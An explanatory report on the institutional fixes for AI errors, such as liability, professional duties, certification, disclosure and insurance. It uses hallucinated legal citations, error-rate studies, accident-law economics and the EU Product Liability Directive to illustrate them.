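# Institutional fixes for unreliable AI outputs: liability, professional duties, certification, disclosure, provenance and insurance

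## What AI errors are and what institutions can do about them

An AI error is an output of an AI system that is false, unsupported or wrong for its purpose, whether or not anyone notices. Developers have made such errors much rarer in the past few years but have not eliminated them. Besides further improvements to the models, one response is an institutional fix, which is a rule, duty, market or organisation that reduces or compensates for the harm of errors without changing the model. Courts, regulators, professional bodies and insurers already use such fixes for other fallible tools, such as aircraft and medical devices, and for fallible people.

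In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a federal lawsuit in Pennsylvania, the plaintiff's attorney cited a 2019 decision called *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* and gave its number in Westlaw, a subscription database of case law. That number belongs to a different case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*, from a federal court in New York. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) uses this example to illustrate the citation errors that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have brought into court filings. The citation looks right because the name has the form of a case name, the date is plausible, and the number leads to a real document. Somebody had to look it up, and the judge addressed it in a written opinion in April 2025. Much of this work fell on people who had never used the tool. Judges in such cases have complained of an "enormous waste of judicial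 resources".

A model's output leads to a loss like this one through the actions of three parties. The developer builds the model. The deployer offers it or runs it for a purpose, as a legal research company does. The user, who in *Bevins* was the attorney, acts on the output. One firm can fill more than one of these roles, and the person who suffers the loss often fills none of them.

### Kinds of error

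A hallucination is an AI error in which the system states something invented. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that does not exist. Hallucinations are the best-known kind of AI error and the easiest to expose, since a search of a complete database finds no match.

A real source cited for something it does not say is harder to catch, because somebody has to open the source and read it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of a person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. The system answers yes and cites a real federal rule that sets a 30-day limit for appeals, but the next paragraph of that rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who relied on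 the answer on day 40 would give up the right to appeal with 20 days left. Errors of this kind also include citing repealed statutes or law from the wrong jurisdiction, and presenting a dissenting opinion as binding. About two-fifths of the court matters involving AI hallucinations include a real authority that does not support the point, according to a public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026).

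The last kind of error is a wrong action. A system that enters the 30-day deadline in a firm's calendar and closes the file on day 31 has made the same legal mistake, but there may be no text for anyone to review before the damage is done. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents (systems that carry out a task in several steps with software tools), separates errors of legal substance from errors in the agent's own procedure, such as misremembering an earlier turn. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems still struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Published error rates mostly concern text, so there is less evidence on wrong actions.

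### Why errors persist

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace hallucination to two stages in the making of a model. In the first, pretraining, developers fit the model to a vast body of text so that it predicts the next word. Suppose that text contained no falsehoods at all. The model would still err, they argue, because producing valid statements is harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones. To make this exact they turn the language model into a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove that

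error rate of the output ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the frequencies in its training text. Both corrections tend to be small. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and only two valid ones, the correct date and "I don't know", and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. The remaining term is the classifier's own error, which cannot be zero for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which can't be inferred from people's names. In a simplified setting, the bound becomes a rule of thumb. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text repeats it often. It is more likely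 to make errors about an obscure appellate decision, which, like many birthdays, may appear only once.

Later stages of training reduce these errors and could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it is unsure. But most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by answering and nothing by abstaining, so it scores best by always answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On one factual test, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong but still scored slightly higher for accuracy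 than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, answering raises the expected score only when the chance *p* of being right satisfies *p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 75%. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models, which answered each of 4,326 questions twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced right answers as well as wrong ones, so the models would score lower on an ordinary leaderboard.

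The statistical half of this account is proved, but only for pretrained models. The half about incentives is less secure because the experiment compares scoring methods without training a model under the new ones. Most of the authors also worked at OpenAI, and their explanation puts much of the blame on benchmarks that the whole field shares. Demir supplies some outside evidence that models answer when they should not. The test asks which of several holdings (the legal conclusions of a case) a court had cited a decision for. Demir removed the correct holding from 1,670 items and added the option "none of these". Six inexpensive language models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text, did so in 30% to 61%. The most cautious of the four, TypeSafe's Jev, had the lowest rate, 30%, but it also declined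 to answer 26% of the items that included the correct holding. Someone has to decide how many needless refusals are acceptable to avoid one wrong citation, and Demir knows of no empirical estimate of that number for legal research.

### How often models err

Liu and colleagues tested whether newer models invent fewer citations. They gave the same 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on filings that courts had flagged, to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free archive. Early models invented about 25% of their citations. A mid-2024 release of GPT-4o invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%. These figures are lower bounds on citation errors, because the researchers counted only cases that did not exist or whose name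 and number did not match, and not real cases cited for the wrong point.

The series follows one company's free product and stops a year ago. Newer models invent far fewer sources but are only somewhat better in other respects. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions from decided Thai cases. Answering from memory, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 statute sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. Weaker models invented 11% to 15%. The best score on the Thai bar's marking scale, with a search tool, was 7.78 out of 10. The same model scored only 8.04 when the researchers gave it the sections the court had relied on, so even the strongest models still misapply Thai statutes.

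This may not carry over to case law, because statutes form a finite, numbered list, while court decisions run to millions. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), which tested older models, the annotator marked 66.9% of references to precedents as hallucinated, compared with 14.8% for statutes.

Tools that look up sources before answering make fewer errors than chatbots that don't, but they still make them. According to Demir, Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that commercial legal research tools, some of them advertised as free of hallucinations, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Those products have changed since. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) shows why vendors and customers can quote very different figures for the same product. When the best system it tested, built on GPT-5,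 answered questions about European data protection law, an average of only 1.5% of the claims in an answer were unsupported. But an answer contained about 18 claims, and 20.1% of answers had at least one unsupported claim, compared with the roughly 24% expected if errors were independent. A lawyer who relies on whole answers faces the 20.1% error rate.

Repetition has a similar effect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture, grouped in fours that differ only in detail. The five best of 18 current models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer all four versions correctly, four times each, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter test, at 92.4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 93.4% on a single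 try to 73.7%. The questions are not a fair sample of everyday work, because the researchers kept only those that some earlier model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images. One person working alone got 90.8% of the basic questions right. About half of the models' shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and anyone who judges a tool by a single trial can miss such failures.

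### Why fewer errors need not mean less harm

The harm from a tool's errors is the product of the number of documents, the number of claims in each, the share of claims that are wrong, the share of wrong claims that nobody catches, and the loss from each uncaught error. Better models lower the share of claims that are wrong, but they can raise some of the other quantities.

Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations into each document and draw on less familiar cases. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 was a landmark mentioned in more than 500 later decisions, while the typical case cited by one GPT-4o release was mentioned in 105. A lawyer recognises a landmark at sight but has to look up a less familiar case. Cheaper drafting may also bring more filings, though this is still a forecast. Harm will not necessarily grow, because a fall from 25% to 1.23% is large enough to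 outweigh a great deal of extra volume. But courts have found more filings with invented citations each year, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes examples from prominent law firms as late as April of that year.

The time and money needed to check an output do not fall with the error rate. At a 25% error rate, a lawyer finds about one invented citation for every four checked. At 6.57%, finding one takes about 15 checks, and at 1.23%, about 81. Because each check takes as much effort but finds fewer errors, a busy user has more reason to skip it, yet a court that receives an invented citation is no better off. Automation only partly helps. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 verify excerpts from legal briefs, it took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, which typically contained two citations. It found 84.4% of the planted errors, but more than half of the passages it flagged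 were not planted errors.

Much of the difficulty of checking a citation comes from how a country publishes its law. In the United States, the official service for federal court records charges by the page, commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a query, and the free archives have gaps. People without a lawyer are the least able to check. Canada has CanLII, a free database run by a non-profit that the country's law societies maintain, and one Canadian tribunal remarked that confirming a case exists takes only "a simple search" there. A public database makes AI errors easier to catch without any change to the model.

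### The mechanisms

Institutional fixes work at different points on the path from model to harm. Liability makes someone pay after harm occurs. Negligence covers only people who failed to take reasonable care, strict liability covers whoever caused the harm, careful or not, and product liability covers the maker of a defective product. A professional duty makes a lawyer, doctor or auditor as responsible for an AI output as for their own work. Certification is an outside body's finding that a tool, person or firm meets a stated standard, ideally made before anyone relies on it. A disclosure mandate requires someone to be told, for example, that a firm used AI or how often the tool errs. Provenance records where an output came from and what has happened to it since, so that a later reader can trace a claim to its source. Insurance spreads the losses that still occur, and the insurer can charge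 careless customers more. Reporting and investigation let other firms learn from one firm's error.

Most of these mechanisms developed around a person who reads, signs or decides. How well they fit an AI system depends on its autonomy, meaning how far it acts without a person reviewing each output before it takes effect. When autonomy is low, as when a model drafts a brief and an attorney reads it before filing, a duty to check can bind the attorney. A company's chatbot has more autonomy when it answers customers directly, and the first person to read an answer is the customer it may mislead. The most autonomous systems include driverless cars and software agents that send messages or spend money on their own. No person is available to carry out a duty to read every output of these systems, so the deployer or the developer has to take precautions in advance.

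## Choosing a mechanism: who can prevent the error, and at what cost

A legislator, court or firm can choose among these mechanisms in four steps: estimate how often the tool errs and what each error costs, find who could prevent the errors most cheaply, ask why that party doesn't already do so, and pick the mechanism that removes that reason. The tools for each step come mostly from the economics of accident law, and this section uses a made-up firm to illustrate them.

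Suppose the firm sends its customers 10,000 AI-written answers a month, and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. Each wrong answer costs a customer $400, so the harm comes to $80,000 a month. The firm could have an employee check every answer before it goes out, at $3 an answer. If checking catches 80% of the errors, it would cost the firm $30,000 a month and save customers $64,000.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

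The usual test for a precaution comes from a sunken barge. On 4 January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, hit a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking, because the bargee, the attendant who should have been aboard, had left 21 hours earlier. The appeals judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge breaks away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent if

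B < P × L

By this reasoning, the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand added that P, the probability of an accident, rises in a storm or a crowded harbour, but that even then the bargee must be free to go ashore at times.

Most precautions lower P, the probability of harm, without bringing it to zero. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) note that Hand did not make clear whether his formula compares total or additional costs and benefits, and they read it as comparing additional ones. Checking costs the example firm $3 an answer (B) and cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 2% to 0.4%. With a loss of $400 per wrong answer, that reduction is worth 1.6% of $400, or $6.40. This is more than the $3 cost, so on their reading a firm that skips the check is negligent.

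With a better model, checking every answer costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 0.94%. At 0.5%, checking would still cost $30,000 a month but would save only $16,000, so a reasonable firm doesn't check everything, and customers go on losing $20,000 a month. Checking some of the answers may still save money overall. If a tenth of them, say those about tax, contain half the errors, checking only those costs $3,000 a month and saves $8,000.

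The firm first needs an error rate, which it can estimate by checking a random sample. If the true rate is 2%, a sample of 500 answers contains about ten errors, of which the checker finds eight. Dividing the observed rate of 1.6% by the catch rate gives 2%, but the 95% range runs from roughly 0.9% to 3.9%, and its lower end is below the break-even point. A sample of 2,000 costs $6,000 and narrows the range to about 1.4% to 2.8%, which is enough to justify checking. To learn the catch rate, the firm can plant known errors, as Liu and colleagues did when they tested GPT-5 as a citation checker.

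### The cheapest cost avoider

Hand's formula shows whether a precaution is worthwhile, but not who should take it. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, proposed putting the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, a party lawyers now call the cheapest cost avoider. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, quote a later version of the test, which selects the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them "and to act on that decision once it is made". The ability to act matters for AI because an employee who reviews answers all day may know exactly which questions the model gets wrong but have no power to change it.

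In the example, customers are poorly placed to prevent the harm. If verifying an answer took each of them $25 worth of time, they would spend $250,000 a month to avoid $80,000 of harm. The developer may be better placed. Suppose 50 similar firms use the same model, and the developer could halve its error rate for $200,000 a month. No single firm would pay that, since it would save its own customers only $40,000. Across all 50 firms, harm and precautions together cost $4 million a month if nobody acts, $2.3 million if only the firms check answers, $2.2 million if only the developer improves the model, and $2.1 million if they do both.

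The cheapest result therefore needs two parties to take care. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that looking for a single cheapest avoider assumes one party's precaution is enough to prevent the accident. Where it isn't, splitting the loss can leave everyone too careless. If the law divides every loss equally between developer and firm, a firm with the improved model would spend $30,000 on checking to save itself $16,000, so it stops checking. A negligence rule avoids this, because a firm that is the only careless party faces the whole loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds the opposite pattern in current law. It describes a human supervisor who is exposed to liability for approving the last step, while the designer of the retrieval system that caused the error is not.

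For AI in general, most writers on the subject would put responsibility for errors on the developer. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, does so because developers control the training data, the design and the safeguards, and can spread the cost through their prices. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports a growing consensus on this, with caveats, but does not argue for it. Herbosch makes an exception for users who understand the risk, such as a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool while fully aware of its error rate. Legislators can also divide fault, as Colorado's 2026 law does between developers and deployers in some discrimination claims, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026).

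Often nobody can tell in advance who could prevent an error most cheaply. For such cases, Calabresi and Melamed advise putting the cost of the error on the party that can most easily bargain with whoever that turns out to be. In the example, that party is the firm. Unlike its customers, it has a contract with the developer, so it can demand a better model, demand that the developer bear a share of the losses, or switch suppliers. A small firm with only one possible supplier has much less bargaining power.

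### Taking care and doing less

A firm decides how carefully to prepare each answer and how many answers to send. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that negligence controls only the level of care. In an example adapted from Schäfer and Schönenberger, each answer is worth $4.50 before the cost of checking and errors, and the firm keeps all of that value. The firm spends $3 checking each answer, and the errors it misses cost customers an average of $1.60 an answer. Under negligence, the firm owes nothing for those errors because it took due care, so it makes $1.50 an answer and has an incentive to send more. Under strict liability, it also pays the $1.60, loses ten cents an answer and stops. This is the right outcome because each answer costs $4.60 in total, more than it is worth.

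Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply, because they only have to measure the harm. Under negligence, the court must work out how much care was worthwhile and how much the firm took. Some care leaves no evidence. Shavell's survey gives the example of how often a driver glances at the mirror, and the same is true of how much attention an employee gives the three-hundredth answer of the day. Strict liability gives firms a reason to take even the care that courts cannot observe, because they pay for every error, whereas a negligence rule does not.

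The drawback of strict liability is that customers who expect full compensation have less reason to be careful. A defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to careless victims, restores some of that incentive, but it does not discourage customers from relying on the tool for more and more decisions. Shavell concludes that strict liability is better where the injurer's amount of activity matters more, and negligence where the victim's does.

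When the error rate is 0.5%, neither rule makes the firm check every answer, so the choice between them affects only who bears the $20,000. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, treat this residual liability separately from liability for carelessness. A legislator could reasonably make the firm pay even though nobody wants it to act differently.

### Why the cheapest avoider does not act

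Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows how the threat of paying damages gets diluted. Let x be a party's spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident and h the harm. Society wants x + p(x)h to be as small as possible. The party, however, pays only if somebody sues, which happens with probability q, and can never pay more than its assets y. It therefore minimises

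x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

If q is below 1, or y is below h, it takes too little care.

In the example, suppose one victim in ten makes a claim. The firm then expects to pay $8,000 a month if it does not check. Checking would save it $6,400 and cost it $30,000, so it won't check, even though its customers would gain $64,000. Checking would pay for itself only if at least about 47% of victims made claims (30,000/64,000). Few people will hire a lawyer over $400, and some never find out that the answer was wrong.

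Victims deciding whether to sue also ignore the effect on other people. In an example from Shavell's survey, a harm of $100 is certain unless the injurer spends $1, which cuts the probability to 1%. Suing costs $200, so no victim sues, the injurer does nothing, and society loses $100. If victims did sue, the expected total cost would be $4. One remedy is to divide the damages by the chance of having to pay them. If one error in ten led to a claim, the example firm would owe $4,000 for each proven error, and checking would again save it $64,000. But a $4,000 award will attract more claims than a $400 one, so the multiplier must fall as claims rise. A fine paid to the state avoids that problem.

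A party that cannot pay for the harm it causes is judgment-proof. The example firm can afford $400 for one wrong answer, but suppose it has only $500,000 in assets and a faulty update could make all 10,000 answers in a month wrong, causing a $4 million loss. Testing the update costs $20,000 and lowers the chance of such a month from 2% to 1%. The test reduces the expected harm to customers by $40,000 but the firm's expected liability by only $5,000, so the firm will not pay for it. The firm also will not willingly insure the full loss, because most of the premium would cover damages it would never have paid.

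Shavell lists several remedies for firms that have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. Courts can hold a richer party with some control over such a firm liable, as they hold employers liable for their employees. Lawmakers can require a minimum level of assets, although this also shuts out small firms whose services are worth the risk. They can make insurance compulsory, which improves care only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. They can also tax the risk itself. A company with $100,000 could not pay for a $1 million accident, but it could pay a $10,000 tax on a 1% chance of one.

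Buyers can sometimes make liability unnecessary. An informed customer of the example firm would pay up to $6.40 more for a checked answer, and checking costs $3, so the firm would check without any law. This fails when customers cannot tell checked answers from unchecked ones, because a careful firm cannot charge more for checking and a careless rival can undercut it by $3. Shavell finds that firms in this position take no care at all unless they are liable, even if buyers correctly judge the average risk. If buyers underestimate that risk, they also buy too much and will not pay extra for a warranty against it. Certification and published error rates address the problem directly by letting buyers see which firms are careful.

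Sometimes the victim knows the answer was wrong but not whether the model, the firm's documents or an employee's edit caused the error. Courts traditionally require a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the harm. If three parties are equally likely to have caused a $400 loss, the probability for each is one third, and nobody pays. Under proportional liability, each would pay about $133. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares this problem to medical malpractice, where a treatment's effect on a patient's recovery can be just as uncertain. Better records would reduce the uncertainty. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that when logs are missing or selectively kept, the burden of proof can shift to the party best placed to have kept them. This would give developers and deployers a reason to keep records that might count against them.

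The last obstacle is that nobody may be measuring the errors. A firm that has never checked a sample of its AI's answers cannot know whether routine checking is worth the cost, and neither can its customers, a court or an insurer. Measuring errors also benefits the firm less than it benefits everyone combined. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that each deployer bears the full cost of its verification, while other deployers share the resulting tools, precedents and safety knowledge. A duty to sample answers and report errors addresses the lack of measurement more directly than damages do.

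### Liability, regulation or both

Unlike liability, regulation sets requirements before any harm occurs and does not depend on anyone suing. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; journal version 1984) compares the two on four questions: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

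For the example firm, ability to pay and the chance of a suit both weigh against relying on liability. It is less clear whether the firm or a regulator knows more about the risk. The firm knows its customers and which of its answers carry high stakes, which a uniform rule would ignore. But a regulator that collects reports from 50 firms may be the first to notice that one model update caused the same error in all of them.

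Liability is generally cheaper to administer than inspection, because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid whether or not anything goes wrong. But lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people for small losses. Shavell's 2005 survey cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. At that rate, getting $20,000 a month to the example firm's customers would cost at least another $20,000. A fixed refund for each confirmed error would be cheaper. It need not weaken the firm's incentive to take care, because the firm rarely knows in advance how much a particular customer stands to lose, so a refund set at the average loss gives it much the same incentive.

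Shavell's model shows why liability and regulation often work better together. In its numerical example, the harm a party could cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the regulator, who cannot tell the parties apart, has to set one standard for all. When regulation is used alone, the best standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than this if parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, or $70,000 and a 65% chance. At $60,000 and 50%, regulation alone does better. When both are used, the best standard falls to $70 in the first case and $76 in the second, because the prospect of damages leads the more dangerous parties to spend more than the standard requires. In the third case, it stays at $86.12 and liability adds nothing. The model leaves out administrative costs, which could change which option is best when the results are close.

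A rule that bars claims against firms that comply with regulation removes that extra incentive. Suppose a regulator requires the example firm to run a $1 automated check that catches 40% of errors. The full $3 check would cost $2 more per answer and prevent another $3.20 of harm. The firm will upgrade to it only if customers can still sue and more than 62.5% of victims claim. If only one victim in ten claims, the firm will stop at the $1 check with or without the bar, so the bar doesn't make it less careful but does deprive customers of compensation.

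Shavell wrote in 1983 that meeting a regulatory standard does not generally give immunity from suit. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue for some protection because courts make mistakes and the risk of an unpredictable judgment can discourage firms from offering useful services. They conclude that compliance should bar liability entirely in some situations and only reduce the penalty in others. For AI tools, a complete bar is hard to justify while regulators know less than firms about how and where the tools fail.

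Other mechanisms also strengthen or weaken each other. Provenance records strengthen liability because victims who can trace an error are more likely to claim. Disclosure can weaken liability if a warning shifts the loss to a user who has no practical way to check the output. Liability can weaken error reporting because a firm that expects its reports to become evidence has a reason to look less hard for errors. The table shows where to start for each reason and what to watch for.

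| Why nobody prevents the error | How to recognise it | Mechanisms to try | What can defeat them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims do not sue | A sample finds far more errors than customers claim for | Fixed refunds, group claims, fines, multiplied damages | Contract terms that waive claims |
| The firm cannot pay | One fault could cost more than its assets and insurance | Compulsory insurance, liability for a richer party with control, safety rules set in advance | An insurer that cannot observe care; a parent company that keeps its distance |
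| The buyer cannot judge quality | Careful and careless tools sell at the same price | Certification, published error rates, strict liability | A test that does not resemble the tool's real use |
| The origin is unknown | Developer, deployer and user each blame another | Provenance records, a shifted burden of proof, proportional liability | Logs that the defendant can edit or delete |
| Nobody counts errors | The firm cannot state its error rate or how it measured it | Required sampling, error reporting, outside audits | Penalties that fall on the firms that report most |

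## Deciding who pays when an AI output causes harm

A liability rule determines whether the payer must have been careless, which party pays, which losses count and who has to prove what. Each choice can change the legal outcome of a single wrong answer. Suppose the example firm sells parts for home appliances. Its chatbot, which runs on another company's model, gives a customer the wrong pressure setting for her water heater. The heater fails, and a new one costs her $400.

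Under negligence, a firm that skips the $3 check when its error rate is 2% owes her the $400. A firm owes her nothing if its employee checked the answer and missed the error, or if it reasonably stopped checking because its error rate had fallen to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the firm pays in all three cases. Product liability falls in between, because she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless but does have to show that the chatbot was defective, which a single wrong answer does not prove.

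She would probably claim from the firm first, because she bought from it and may not know who built the model. A right to sue the developer as well helps her if the firm is insolvent, and it puts pressure on the company best able to improve the model. The law can also make her bear part of the loss if she was careless, for example by ignoring a maximum pressure printed on the heater.

Courts routinely compensate property damage, such as a broken heater, and personal injury, such as a scald. If the wrong answer had instead led her to pay $400 for an unnecessary repair visit, she would have suffered pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or property damage. Courts in many countries compensate pure economic loss caused by carelessness only in special circumstances, partly because such losses can spread to many people. Most errors in legal, tax and customer-service answers cause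 losses of this kind.

The burden of proof determines who wins when evidence is missing. The customer has a copy of the answer, but the firm has the logs and the developer has the test results. If she must prove a defect without seeing the logs or the test results, she will usually lose.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The broadest new statute on these questions is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules unless a software update, an AI system's continued learning or another change substantially modifies them.

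Liability under the Directive does not depend on fault. Software counts as a product even when customers only use it online. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on someone else's product. In the example, the firm is therefore probably the manufacturer of the chatbot, and the developer is the manufacturer of the model, which is a component. If a defect in the model broke the heater, the customer can claim the full $400 from either. If the developer is outside the EU, the customer can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU. The position is less clear if an employee used AI to draft an email to her, because the Directive does not cover services as such.

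Small claims also become possible. In Austria, the owner used to bear the first €500 of property damage, so this customer would have received nothing. The new rules remove that deductible, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Warnings alone cannot make an unsafe product safe, so a notice under the chat window that the chatbot may make mistakes is not a complete defence. But releasing a better model does not by itself make the earlier one defective. Courts will have to decide what error rate the public is entitled to expect from a chatbot, and that rate will probably differ between a pressure setting and a film recommendation.

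### Lost money and information

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the Directive, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. Pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim. The table applies these limits to several errors.

| What the AI error causes | Is this kind of loss covered? |
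|---|---|
| The heater scalds the customer | Yes, including medical costs and lost income |
| The heater in her home breaks | Yes |
| A heater she uses only in her café breaks | No |
| The software destroys family photos that she cannot recover | Yes |
| The software destroys files that she uses partly for work | No |
| She pays for a repair visit she did not need | No |
| She misses a court deadline and loses a benefit claim | No |

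The Directive's strict liability does not cover lost money, so it does not apply to most of the errors described so far, including the invented citations and the mistaken 30-day deadline. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. The Directive's strict liability does not cover these losses either, so customers have to rely on their contract or on other national law, which the Directive leaves in place.

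The Directive may not cover harm caused by a chatbot's text. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, excludes information, such as the content of media files and e-books, from the definition of a product. The European Union did not specify whether an answer that a chatbot writes on demand is such information or part of how the software works.

In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided a similar question under the 1985 directive. A newspaper column had advised readers to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. A developer would argue that a chatbot's wrong pressure setting is also just advice. The customer could reply that a chatbot is made to compose answers, whereas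 a newspaper only carries advice. She could add that the Directive expressly covers damage that software causes "through its execution", and that under another recital manufacturers remain liable for a product's unexpected behaviour if they designed it to be capable of such behaviour. Her reading fits the Directive's purpose better, but it remains uncertain until a court adopts it. If the software set the heater's pressure itself, the difficulty would largely disappear, because the software's own action would cause the damage.

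### Evidence and presumptions

Under the Directive, the customer still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the chatbot's answer and the heater's manual, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the defendant to compile new documents. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

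The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A product without legally required logging meets the first condition. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such defects. If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, perhaps because it would require explaining the inner workings of an AI system, the claimant only has to show that the product was probably defective or that the defect probably caused the damage. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

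If the developer's tests show that the chatbot often confuses two heater models, the customer has strong evidence of a defect. But she may still lose if the tests show one error in 200 and sensible safeguards. The hardest case is a firm that never ran any tests. It has to disclose only the evidence it has, so having no test results does not trigger the presumption that applies when a firm fails to disclose evidence. A legal duty to sample outputs would fill this gap.

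Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while they controlled the product. A developer might raise this defence over one strange answer, but the customer can reply that models are well known to invent facts. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that their own updates introduce, and they cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

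### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

EU countries have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many have been slow. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Another twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had taken no public steps. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December. But Januschewsky found that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. A directive does not apply directly between private parties, so an Austrian customer would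 have to rely mainly on the old law until a new one passes.

The national laws will also differ, even though the Directive is meant to make them uniform. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, Finland's draft omits the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany and at least eight other countries keep it. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" a claimant must face. A customer in Helsinki might therefore win a case that she would lose in Berlin. Countries must publish the final judgments of their higher courts, and the European Commission must report on how the Directive works by December 2030. If almost none of those judgments concern chatbots' answers, the likely reason is that the Directive excludes information and lost money.

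The Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have covered some of the excluded losses by making fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the harmful output. It could have helped people who had lost only money, but only where national law already compensated such losses. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

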